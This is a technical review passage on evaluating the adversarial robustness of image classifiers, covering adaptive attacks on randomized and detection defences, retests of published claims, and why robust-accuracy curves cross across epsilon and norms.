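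The detector rejects an image if the shift is too large for at least one other label. Suppose a genuine photograph of a cat has a lead of 5 without noise and 4 with it, a shift of 1. PGD keeps raising the wrong label's score for as long as it runs, so its result might have a lead of 35 without noise and 8 with it, a shift of 27, which is large enough for the detector to reject it. A Carlini–Wagner example, by contrast, sits so close to the boundary that its lead is near zero, and noise easily pushes it back to the correct label.

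The developers tried an adaptive attack, PGD with gradients averaged over the noise. This produces examples that stay misclassified when noise is added, but the loss still rewards a very large lead for the wrong class, so the detector kept working. The developers claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

Tramèr and colleagues changed the loss. They took an ordinary image x_t from another class and made the altered image x′ imitate its logits z:

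minimize ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂²

If an image has ordinary logits, the gap between its highest logit and the others is also ordinary. The new attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the resulting images when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. Averaging the new loss over the noise reduced detection to 0%, below the false alarm rate on genuine images. The original evaluation had also averaged over the noise, but it used the wrong loss.

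Another of the thirteen defences is a simpler example, although its developers had not tried an adaptive attack. The network turns an image into a list of features g(x) and picks the label whose fixed centre μ is nearest. Standard attacks reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 24%. The logits resembled those of a distilled network, with one near zero and the rest near −200, but dividing them by a constant reduced accuracy only to 18%. Minimizing the squared distance to a wrong label's centre, ‖g(x′) − μ‖₂², reduced it to below 0.5%. The same loss would be worth trying on Wang's 2026 defence, which also classifies by distance.

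### Gradients for random and non-differentiable models

Expectation over transformation attacks a randomised defence by averaging the gradient over n random draws, and it can fail if n is too small. If the true average gradient for one pixel is 1, and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 5, a single draw has the right sign 58% of the time, an average of 20 draws 81%, and an average of 100 draws 98%. Attacks in the ℓ∞ norm use only the signs, so averaging too few draws moves many pixels the wrong way. Each step requires n gradients instead of one.

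Averaging gradients also works against some models that are not random. In k-winners-take-all, the loss jumps between plateaus when the image changes by less than 0.1%, and the gradient describes only the current plateau. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging 20,000 gradients, computed at randomly shifted copies of the image, at each of 100 steps. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. AutoAttack had left a version of this defence at 18.50%.

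Attackers usually handle steps without a usable gradient by using backward pass differentiable approximation. For example, if a defence rounds every colour value to one of 16 levels, the attacker computes the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. This gradient is inexact but usually points in roughly the right direction. A bad approximation can make an attack fail, but it can't create a false success, because the altered image still has to fool the real model.

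One of the thirteen defences compresses each image before classifying it. Its developers made adversarial examples on the classifier alone and showed that compression removed them. Every step of the compression was differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues attacked the compression and classifier together without needing a substitute. On MNIST, they needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

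### What the curve means when answers are random

For a classifier that always gives the same answer, an altered image either causes an error or doesn't. A randomized classifier labels the same image correctly with some probability q. An attacker with budget ε wants the altered image with the lowest q, and there are several ways to score the result:

- On one draw, the image counts as correct or wrong depending on luck.
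- Averaged over many draws, it contributes q to the accuracy.
- If the attacker may submit the image k times and needs one error, it contributes q^k, provided that the draws are independent.

The first is a noisy estimate of the second, and the third can be far lower. In the invented example below, classifier C is right 90% of the time on the worst version of every image, while classifier D is always right on 70% of images and always wrong on the rest.

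| Attacker's tries | Accuracy of C (%) | Accuracy of D (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 70 |
| 4 | 66 | 70 |
| 10 | 35 | 70 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 70 |

At a single ε, the ranking of the two classifiers depends on how many tries the attacker gets. This matters in practice wherever an attacker can resubmit a file. Tramèr and colleagues found that a defence based on generative models misclassified even unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time. At 5%, someone who submitted the same untouched image 20 times would have a 64% chance of at least one error. The remedy is to average more random samples inside the classifier, which makes it slower.

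### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a randomised defence that combines predictions in an unusual way. It makes four copies of a CIFAR image at resolutions from 32×32 down to 4×4, adds noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour, and feeds all four to the network at once. A separate small classifier at each layer then makes a prediction. The defence uses the earlier layers because when an attack changes the final output from dog to car, for example, the classifiers at those layers mostly still predict dog.

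A procedure called CrossMax combines the predictions:

1. From each layer's logits, subtract that layer's highest logit.
2. From each label's results, subtract the highest value that any layer gave it.
3. Give each label the median of its results, or the k-th highest, as its final score.

Suppose two layers give dog and car logits of (5, 2) and (4, 2), and an attack has changed a third layer's logits to (0, 30). Plain averaging gives 3 for dog and 11.3 for car, so the prediction is car. The first step of CrossMax changes the three layers' logits to (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−30, 0), and the second step leaves them unchanged. The medians are 0 for dog and −2 for car, so CrossMax predicts dog despite the attacked layer.

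The best combination used no adversarial training. Under the version of AutoAttack for randomized models, at 8/255, it reached 71.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Adding a little adversarial training raised these figures to 78.13% and 51.28%. The CIFAR-10 results come from only 128 images, so the sampling margin on 71.88% is almost ±8 points.

The paper also lists the accuracy left after each attack, and those figures are lower.

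| Network without adversarial training | Headline accuracy (%) | Left after both attacks (%) | Best on RobustBench at the time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, three models combined | 71.88 | 68.75 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-100, one model | 46.29 | 30.08 | 42.67 |
| CIFAR-100, three models combined | 48.16 | 37.32 | 42.67 |

The headline figures apparently come from running the finished adversarial images through the network once more, with fresh noise. Some images that had fooled the network during the attack did not fool it again. Scoring on one draw of noise is legitimate, but a stricter count, which treats every image that fooled the network during the attack as a failure, turns a lead of about 5 points on CIFAR-100 into a deficit of about 5. The choice does not affect a deterministic rival's score, because an image that fools it once fools it every time.

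Fort and Lakshminarayanan had other evidence in the images produced by attacking their network. Attacks on ordinary networks produce what looks like noise. When the researchers followed the gradient of their network for 400 steps, with changes of up to 128/255, a pear became two apples and an elephant became a green, spiky dinosaur. They proposed that a model whose adversarial examples make sense to people will usually be robust.

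Another experiment in the same paper weakens that inference. It produced recognizable pictures with ordinary pretrained classifiers by adding noise, small shifts and several resolutions to the attack. The defence has all three built in, so its meaningful gradients may come from this smoothing rather than from robustness. A gradient that leads to a picture of a dinosaur also does not rule out a smaller, noise-like change within 8/255 that would fool the classifier.

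"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" checked for gradient masking by replacing the last step of CrossMax with a plain average in an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model. Accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%, and the paper argued that masking would have made it collapse. But the check left the random noise and both subtractions in place, so it could rule out masking only in that last step.

### A retest with an error of its own

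Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, concluded that the defence was not robust and that gradient masking explained its scores. The design has two obvious causes of masking. The noise makes each gradient unreliable, and the median passes the gradient back mainly through whichever layer is in the middle. Once the attack has shifted that layer, another takes its place, and the last gradient contained little information about the new one.

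Their attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's result, and they reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the code kept each round within 8/255 of that round's starting image instead of the original, so the changes accumulated. He measured total changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and 20 rounds could reach 160/255.

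Measured accuracy can't fall below true accuracy if every image counted as a successful attack lies within ε of its original. Here some didn't, so the near-zero figures set no upper limit on the defence's accuracy at 8/255. Measuring the distance between each final image and its original would have caught the mistake. Zhang and his co-author Florian Tramèr acknowledged it in December 2024. The paper's February 2025 revision kept the verdict that the defence is not robust.

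Fort also ran adaptive attacks within the budget, on a stronger model than the public demonstration version that Zhang and colleagues had attacked. He reported a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. An undefended network would score close to zero, so the defence does provide some robustness. But if the true figure is near 20%, it is less than half the original claim and far below the 42.67% of the adversarially trained network that the defence was supposed to have outperformed.

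His reply raises an objection to the curve itself. At a lecture, he showed the audience two images that had fooled the model after changes of at most 8/255, and asked them to choose from a short list of labels. Most people agreed with the model that the altered house was a road and the altered sea a mountain. If a change within ε alters what an image shows, the attack has not caused an error and the measured accuracy is too low. Two chosen images and a short list of answers can't show how often this happens. A fair test would ask people to label a random sample of the successful attacks, along with the originals.

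### Purification by diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used one to clean images before classification. Their defence, DiffPure, adds noise to the incoming image, which should mask the attacker's changes, then removes the noise with the diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) explain that there must be enough noise to remove the adversarial change but not so much that it destroys the content of the image.

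Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 is about eight times as large as a change of 8/255 at any one pixel, but it may still be too small to mask an attack. The attacker's changes all push the score in the same direction, while the noise mostly cancels out. In the earlier example, where the score is the plain sum of 3,072 colour values, the worst change at 8/255 shifts the score by seven times the standard deviation that the noise causes in it. Experiments are needed to show how much of such a pattern survives the denoising steps.

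Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against adaptive attacks. They computed gradients through the whole cleaning process with the adjoint method, which reconstructs intermediate results during the backward pass instead of storing them. They also tried averaged and substituted gradients. They reported 71.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8/255 under the randomized version of AutoAttack.

Other researchers soon questioned whether such attacks were strong enough. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three reasons general-purpose attacks on purification fail: gradients vanish or explode over the long chain of steps, computing them takes too much memory, and the purification process is random. It presents an attack designed to overcome these obstacles and reports success against purification defences. Lee and Kim re-examined DiffPure in the same year and recommended settings for both attack and defence.

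Newer methods steer the denoising, for example towards the input image. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) points out that there are not even basic recommendations for evaluating these methods, so their scores are hard to compare. DiffPure's 71.29% was still the score new defences tried to beat in 2026, although it has always been only an upper limit on DiffPure's robust accuracy.

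### Oscillatory networks, a claim from 2026

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* and make a claim much like the one from 2024. They report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 86.81% clean accuracy, without training on adversarial examples. They estimate that training took 358 times less computation than it did for a leading adversarially trained network.

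AKOrN is a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators. Each unit is a point on a circle, and over a few steps it turns towards a direction that depends on the image and on its neighbours. A disturbance to a few units should therefore fade as the others pull them back. The units start at random positions. Before ordinary training, the network learns without labels to predict one altered view of an image from another.

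The researchers used the randomized version of AutoAttack, averaging 20 gradients per step. They also ran PGD, Square and a transfer attack using examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50. They tested one budget in each of two norms, so there is no curve. The table gives their ℓ∞ results in percent.

| Test | AKOrN alone | AKOrN with predictive training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.99 | 86.81 |
| AutoAttack, randomized version | 64.98 | 76.63 |
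| Transferred from ResNet-50 | 67.05 | 70.59 |

The white-box attack does more damage than the transferred one to AKOrN alone, as it should, but less when predictive training is added. The white-box accuracy of 76.63% with predictive training, an average over five networks, therefore seems to be at least 6 points too high. The same reversal appears in the ℓ2 norm, where accuracy was 82.11% under PGD and 78.52% under the transferred attack. If each network is judged by its lowest accuracy, the benefit of predictive training shrinks from 11.65 points to 5.6.

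Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the accuracy further. In the network's favour, the gradient-free Square attack was less effective than the gradient-based ones, leaving accuracy at 81.81%. PGD also became more effective with more steps, lowering accuracy to 79.80% after 10 and 76.10% after 100. Accuracy had nearly levelled off by 100 steps, but this can also happen when an attack is stuck.

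An adapted attack could begin by removing the randomness. One version of the network with fixed starting positions scored 76.81% in the researchers' own tests, so the random starts do not seem to produce the high score. An attacker can run the full AutoAttack on that version, including the targeted attacks and Square, and combine the results image by image. On the random version, the attacker would need to increase the number of averaged gradients until accuracy stopped falling, and report whether the final score came from fresh draws or repeated tries. Increasing ε until accuracy reaches zero would supply the missing curve. The loss also needs checking, since nobody has yet shown that the usual ones suit a network of coupled oscillators.

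Better transferred attacks are also possible. Transferred examples work best between similar models, and a ResNet-50 has little in common with an oscillator network. The researchers' list of trial runs includes two networks with identical listed settings, one with 75.85% robust accuracy and the other with 30.13%. Either training is unstable or some unlisted setting differed. Either way, the weaker network closely resembles the stronger one, so a natural next test would be to attack the stronger network with adversarial examples made on the weaker one.

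## Five CIFAR-10 classifiers whose order depends on epsilon

The failed defences above lost their lead because an attack had overstated their accuracy. Even with a perfect attack, the order of two classifiers can depend on ε if their true curves cross. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found that the measured curves of five small CIFAR-10 networks crossed several times, and argued that accuracy at one ε is not enough to rank classifiers.

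The five networks share one design, with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units, and differ in how they were trained:

- ST is ordinary training, with no defence.
- AT is adversarial training on PGD examples.
- KW, a method by Wong and Kolter, computes an upper limit on the loss that any change within ε could cause, and trains the network to lower that limit.
- MMR+AT adds a penalty to adversarial training when a training image lies close to the decision boundary, or close to the edge of the region in which the network is linear.
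- MMR-Universal applies a similar penalty in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms at once, which also protects against the norms in between.

The first four networks come from *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018), and the fifth comes from *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019). The table gives accuracy in percent, converted from the errors that Risse and colleagues report.

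| ε (ℓ∞) | ST | AT | KW | MMR+AT | MMR-Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40 | 62 | 57 | 58 | 46 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 32 | 43 | 37 | 26 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 8 | 27 | 16 | 9 |

AT is first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last of the four defended networks at 8/255. It is last by only one percentage point, so a slightly better attack on MMR-Universal could reverse the order of those two. The change between AT and KW is much larger, from a 5-point lead for AT to a 19-point lead for KW.

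The table ranks five particular networks, not training methods at 8/255. The defended networks were built for an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. In the AutoAttack retest, a larger network trained on PGD examples at 8/255 kept 44% accuracy at that budget, compared with 8% for this one.

### Whether the crossing is real

Risse and colleagues drew the ℓ∞ curves with PGD, using the default settings of a public attack library. KW's 11-point lead over AT at 4/255 would disappear if PGD had overstated KW's accuracy by 11 points more than AT's.

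Proofs about the same networks settle part of the question. Croce and Hein ran several attacks on the first 1,000 test images at 2/255 and certified as many of those images as they could. The next table gives their errors converted to accuracy in percent, with clean accuracies for the full test set.

| Network | Clean | Measured at 2/255 | Certified at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 72.9 | 47.5 | 11.5 |
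| MMR+AT | 64.6 | 51.3 | 45.8 |
| KW | 61.1 | 53.4 | 52.0 |
| MMR-Universal | 53.0 | 36.2 | 36.2 |

At 2/255, KW's true accuracy on these images is at least 52.0% and AT's is at most 47.5%, so KW is ahead by at least 4.5 points, however many adversarial examples the attacks missed. At ε = 0, where accuracy doesn't depend on an attack, AT is ahead by 11.8 points. The true curves therefore cross below 2/255, unless the first 1,000 images are very unrepresentative.

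AT's lead at 1/255 is unproved. Proving it would require certifying more than 57% of images for AT at that budget, and adversarially trained networks are hard to certify, as the 11.5% in the table shows. Proving KW's leads at larger budgets would require certified accuracies above 32% at 4/255 and above 8% at 8/255. That seems achievable, since KW's attack gap at 2/255 is at most 1.4 points, but the gap could widen as ε grows.

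For the ℓ2 curves, Risse and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack, whose reliability varies with the dataset. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) compared it with other attacks on differently trained networks. Accuracy under Carlini–Wagner was up to 62 points higher than under the best attack on MNIST, but less than 2 points higher on CIFAR-10. This is reassuring for the CIFAR-10 crossings, although that study ran the attack with four times as many binary-search steps per image as Risse and colleagues did.

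The attack can also do well on average but greatly overestimate the smallest change needed for particular images. For one traffic-sign network, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein could compute the true smallest ℓ2 change for 12,596 of 12,630 test images. The Carlini–Wagner distance was at least 10% too large on 18.5% of the test set and 235% too large on the worst image.

### Crossings among sixteen defences

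Dong and colleagues also found that the order of classifiers changed with ε in their benchmark of 16 models, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a PGD-trained network had higher clean accuracy than TRADES, 87.3% against 84.9%. Under white-box attack, TRADES was more accurate at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255) and less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255), so the two measured curves cross at least twice. Dong and colleagues recommend reporting whole curves as the main result.

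Their figures also show that a weak attack can change the ε at which two curves cross. ADP, a group of networks trained to make different mistakes, has 94.1% clean accuracy, well above the PGD-trained network's. Under FGSM both score 56.0% at 8/255, so their curves meet there. Under BIM, the iterative version of FGSM, ADP falls to 50% by an ε of about 0.008, or 2/255, while the PGD-trained network stays above 50% until 0.030. The crossing is therefore below 2/255. Even full curves, if drawn with FGSM, would have favored ADP at every ε up to 8/255.

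### How far the order can change

Risse and colleagues explain why the curves can cross with an invented example in two dimensions. Two classifiers separate the same points perfectly. The first has a smooth boundary that passes close to half of the points and far from the rest. The second has a winding boundary that keeps a moderate distance from all of them. At some ε, the first classifier has 50% accuracy and the second has 100%. At twice that ε, the first still has 50%, but the second drops to 0%.

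They also prove that the order can change as often as one likes. Pick any two finite sets of epsilons with no member in common. Then some data and two classifiers exist such that one classifier is more accurate at every ε in the first set and the other at every ε in the second. Seven one-pixel "images" are enough to see how the proof works, if the pixel may take any value:

- Class 0 has two images at −11.5 and two at −13.5.
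- Class 1 has one image at 10.5 and two at 12.5.
- Classifier A answers "class 1" from −10 upwards, and classifier B from 10 upwards.

Both classifiers label all seven images correctly. Class 1 lies more than 20 away from A's boundary, so a small change can fool A only on class 0. Similarly, a small change can fool B only on class 1. Each curve therefore depends on only one class, so whoever places the images can shape the two curves separately.

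| ε | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 2 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 3 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 4 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

After the first image, each step makes the current leader misclassify two more images, which puts it one behind. Adding more pairs further out gives more reversals, and the pairs' positions determine the ε at which each one happens. The paper's main text states the result for any two disjoint sets, but its proof covers only finite ones. It also swaps the two classifiers, an error that is easy to fix. The restriction to finite sets hardly matters because testers only use finitely many epsilons. The theorem doesn't show how often trained networks' curves cross, and the measurements above are better evidence of that.

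In 2020 most researchers were not looking for crossings. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine-learning conferences of 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results at a single ε, including the paper that introduced MMR-Universal, and five gave results at two or more. Only the other five considered a wide range. Three of those studied randomized smoothing, which yields a guaranteed distance for each image and so produces a curve anyway, and one had theoretical reasons for treating the error as a function of ε. The fifth was *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*.

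### A change of slope at the training epsilon

Testing at one ε also affects how people train. Risse and colleagues plotted ℓ∞ curves for MMR+AT networks trained at ε = 0.1 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images. Both curves change slope at about 0.1, which suggests that training may have moved the decision boundary just over 0.1 away from the images and no further. The PGD-trained MNIST network behaved similarly, with accuracy that held up to ε = 0.3 and then collapsed.

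The training loss makes this plausible. For an image at distance d from the boundary, the margin penalty has the form

penalty = max(0, 1 − d/γ)

where γ is a distance chosen in advance. An image at distance γ adds no more to the loss than one at 2γ, so the penalty, like adversarial training, gives the network no reason to become robust beyond a set limit.

On MNIST, the change of slope is real. In the flat part of the curve, at 0.1, Croce and Hein's attacks and proofs give exactly the same accuracy for this network, so a stronger attack couldn't lower it. That accuracy is 96.4% on 1,000 images, only slightly below the network's clean accuracy of 98.8%. In the steep part, each image lost is one on which an attack fooled the network.

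It is less certain that the training ε caused the change, because the plot included only one such network per dataset. Retraining at 0.05 and 0.2 would be a good test. If the change of slope moved with the training ε, the obvious explanation would be that the network had fitted to the threshold. If it stayed at 0.1, the cause would more likely lie in the images.

### The same classifier in another norm

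A curve in one norm sometimes determines the curve in another. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, showed this for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of pixel values with a threshold. If w holds the weights and b the offset, the distance from an image x to the boundary is

d(x) = |w·x + b| ÷ (size of w)

For ℓ∞ changes, the size of w is the sum of the absolute weights, because the attacker can move every pixel at once. It is the Euclidean length of w for ℓ2 changes, and the largest absolute weight for ℓ1 changes, where the best attack spends everything on one pixel. Switching norms divides every image's distance by the same number, so the curve stretches or shrinks along the ε axis and keeps its shape. (The formula lets pixel values go below 0 or above 1, so for real images it is only approximate.)

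Two accuracy curves that cross in the ℓ2 norm may not cross in the ℓ∞ norm, because changing the norm can rescale the two classifiers' distances by different factors. Suppose A has weights (1, 0) and B has weights (1, 1), and two images lie at ℓ2 distances of 1 and 3 from A's boundary and 1.3 and 2.5 from B's. B is more accurate at ε = 1.1, and A is more accurate at ε = 2.7. In the ℓ∞ norm, A's distances stay at 1 and 3 but B's shrink to 0.92 and 1.77, so B is never more accurate. The effect can be far stronger for photographs. If a linear classifier gives equal weight to all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, its ℓ∞ distances are about 55 times smaller than its ℓ2 distances, whereas a classifier that uses only one value has the same distances in both norms.

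When the decision boundary is curved, the shape of the accuracy curve can also depend on the norm. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola. The ℓ2 curve drops from 100% to zero in a single step, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves fall in several steps because distances in those norms depend on the orientation of the nearest stretch of boundary.

Risse and colleagues also report that real networks can change order between norms. In their curves, an MMR+AT network trained for ℓ2 robustness beats MMR-Universal at 2/255 in ℓ∞ but loses to it at 0.1 in ℓ2. The ℓ2 result is doubtful, because Croce and Hein's 2019 attacks at that budget left the MMR+AT network with 53.9% accuracy and MMR-Universal with 48.1%. The networks' certified accuracies, 45.8% and 46.4% respectively, are too close to decide the true order.

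### Which epsilons matter

If two curves cross, someone has to decide which side of the crossing is relevant. The usual budgets give little guidance. Risse and colleagues could find no published reasons for them, and Croce and Hein say that they tried to match earlier papers in ℓ∞ and ℓ2. They then derived the ℓ1 budget from the other two with a rule that holds approximately for linear classifiers:

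ℓ2 budget ≈ √(ℓ1 budget × ℓ∞ budget)

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ1 budget of 2 and an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 give an ℓ2 budget of 0.125, slightly more than the intended 0.1. The three budgets are therefore roughly consistent, but two of them were taken from earlier work.

The data can at least set an upper limit on ε. Risse and colleagues found that the smallest ℓ∞ distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes is 0.27. No classifier can be both accurate and fully robust once ε reaches half that distance, 0.135. If a cat and a dog are 0.27 apart, an image midway between them is within 0.135 of both, and whatever label the classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of them. Risse and colleagues put the limit at the full distance, about 0.27, which is twice as high as it should be.

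| Dataset | Smallest ℓ∞ distance between classes | Half of it | Usual ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.1 or 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 (34/255) | 0.031 (8/255) |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 (9/255) | 0.016 (4/255) |

All of these budgets are within the limit, but a budget of 0.1, which is modest on MNIST, would exceed it on the traffic signs. The single closest pair of images sets the limit, so a perfect score is impossible beyond it, but most images could still be safe at much larger budgets.

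It also considers only images in the dataset, and a person can make a closer one. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that, according to human labellers, changed their class, while the classifier provably kept its old label. The accuracy curve counts such an image as a success, although the classifier is now wrong. They also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples make this error more common. Where epsilon is large enough to allow such changes, a higher curve can therefore mean a worse classifier. Certification doesn't help, because it proves that the classifier keeps a label that is now wrong.

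Many researchers choose ε by asking whether people notice the change, which is a stricter condition than whether they can still name the object. Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that 8/255 is close to the limit of what people overlook:

- *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tested people directly. They did poorly at small ε and much better at large ε, and the paper suggests that changes of 8/255 may be too easy to notice.
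- *Busting the Paper Ballot* judged changes to ballot marks imperceptible up to 8/255 and noticeable from 16/255.
- *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) used LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. Its 8/255 attacks scored 0.067 on average, about the same as cropping two pixels and resizing (0.074). A minority of the changes were visible on close inspection.
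- *RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has average LPIPS scores of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255.

The RAID scores vary widely between images at the same ε because, as Göpfert and colleagues explained in 2019, the same change is easier to see in some images than in others. They concluded that no norm can match human perception exactly.

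Noticeability matters most when a person checks the images. The 2025 human study argues that small changes are then more dangerous because an operator would spot large ones, which favours comparing classifiers at the low end of the curve. When nobody checks the images, the limit on epsilon is the point at which the original label is no longer correct. Researchers who can't settle on one epsilon can check whether their conclusion depends on it. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) used 4/255 throughout, repeated its main comparison at 8/255 and found the same trends.

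For CIFAR-10, these limits make some crossings more important than others. AT and KW change places below 2/255, where the changes to an image are hard to see and don't affect its correct label, so anyone choosing between them would need to know how large a change the attacker can make. The second crossing of TRADES and the PGD-trained network lies somewhere between 13/255 and 38/255. At the upper end of that range, some test images conflict with each other, and few people would care which classifier is more accurate.

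## Thirty public models ranked by their whole curves in 2026

Leaderboards still rank classifiers at a single ε, as most papers did when Risse and colleagues reviewed them in 2020. *VanillaBench* lists four tracks on RobustBench: 98 CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ norm, 20 in ℓ2, 38 CIFAR-100 models and 30 ImageNet models. Each track uses one norm and one ε, and none covers ℓ0 or ℓ1. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues measured whole curves in the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms for 20 CIFAR-10 networks (C1 to C20) and 10 ImageNet networks (I1 to I10), using 1,000 test images for each model and norm. They ranked the networks by the area under the curve.

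### Attacks that adjust their own radius

The curves come from minimum-norm attacks, which need only one run per image. Several of these attacks follow a pattern that Pintor, Brendel and colleagues set out in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021). Their attack, FMN, works like PGD inside a radius that keeps changing. It measures progress by the lead, which is the correct label's logit minus the highest other logit and is negative when the model misclassifies the image.

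FMN updates the radius at every iteration, according to what has happened so far:

- If no error has turned up yet, the new radius is the size of the current change plus the lead divided by the size of the gradient. This is where the image would reach the boundary if the lead kept falling at its present rate.
- If the current image is misclassified, the radius shrinks by a fraction γ, and it never exceeds the smallest successful change found so far.
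- If the current image is classified correctly but an earlier one was not, the radius grows by the fraction γ.

The attack then takes one gradient step to lower the lead and brings the result back inside the radius and the valid range of pixel values. Both γ and the step size decrease during the run, so the search settles near the boundary.

Suppose the lead is 6 and falls by 2 for each 1/255 of change. The first radius is then 3/255. If the attack finds an error there and γ is 10%, the next radius is 2.7/255. If the attack fails at that radius and γ has dropped to 8%, the radius grows to 2.92/255, and a success there makes this the smallest successful radius so far. The search can still settle on a part of the boundary that isn't the nearest. A later version, described in *HO-FMN* (2024), starts with no limit on the radius so that the attack can explore freely in its first steps.

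Scionis and colleagues applied the same idea to APGD, the strongest part of AutoAttack. Their version keeps APGD's gradient steps and checkpoints but gives each image its own radius, which shrinks after a success and grows after a failure. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. At a checkpoint, the attack can halve the step and resume from the best adversarial example found so far. Cinà and colleagues had obtained distances by running ordinary APGD repeatedly at different budgets. That search was partly why APGD took three times as long as another leading attack on ImageNet in ℓ1.

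### Dividing a fixed number of queries

In the 2026 study, Scionis and colleagues could choose from seven attacks, most of which can also start from random points or target a particular wrong label. Running every variant would take a lot of computation, so they built ensembles that use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. A query here is one forward or one backward pass through the network, so an ordinary gradient step uses two.

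A greedy rule divides the queries. It starts with none assigned and considers every permitted way of giving one attack more of them. Each option gets a score:

score = improvement in the ensemble's attack index ÷ extra queries

The attack index, defined below, measures how close the ensemble comes to the best result of the whole pool. The rule repeatedly picks the option that raises the index most per query, until the budget runs out or no option raises it further. If 200 queries for one attack would raise the index by 4 points and 1,000 queries for another would raise it by 7, the rule picks the first, which gains 0.02 points per query compared with 0.007. This greedy approach may miss a better combination, but there are too many combinations to try them all.

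In ℓ∞, the 12,000-query ensemble uses 7,500 queries for the new version of APGD, 3,500 for an attack called PDPGD and 1,000 for FMN. The smaller ensembles are early stages of the larger ones, so a user can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same run later.

The researchers chose these allocations on 17 of the networks and tested them on the other 13. The average attack index differed by less than 0.4 points between the two groups. However, nine of the 13 held-out networks come from the same paper or model collection as one of the 17, so this small difference is weak evidence of how the ensembles would do on an unfamiliar kind of defence.

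### Area, attack index and defence index

An invented example with five images shows how the three measures work. Classifier P has been tested with two attacks, and the table also gives the smallest distances found for a second classifier, Q.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, attack 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| P, attack 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| P, smallest | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
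| Q, smallest | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Larger of P and Q | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Each of the five images adds a fifth to the accuracy until ε reaches that image's distance, so the area under the whole curve is the average distance. For P's combined curve, that is 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4.

The attack index, which comes from AttackBench, scores one attack against that combined curve:

attack index = (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area for this attack) ÷ (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area for the combined curve)

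Here ε₀ is the smallest ε at which the combined curve reaches zero, which is 6 in the example. The areas only cover ε up to ε₀, so attack 1's distance of 8 counts as 6 and its area is 3.6. P has 80% clean accuracy, so its area without any attack would be 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. Attack 1 therefore scores (4.8 − 3.6) ÷ (4.8 − 3.4) = 86%, and attack 2, with an area of 4.0, scores 57%. A score of 100% would mean that no other attack in the pool found a smaller change for any image, but a better attack might still exist outside the pool.

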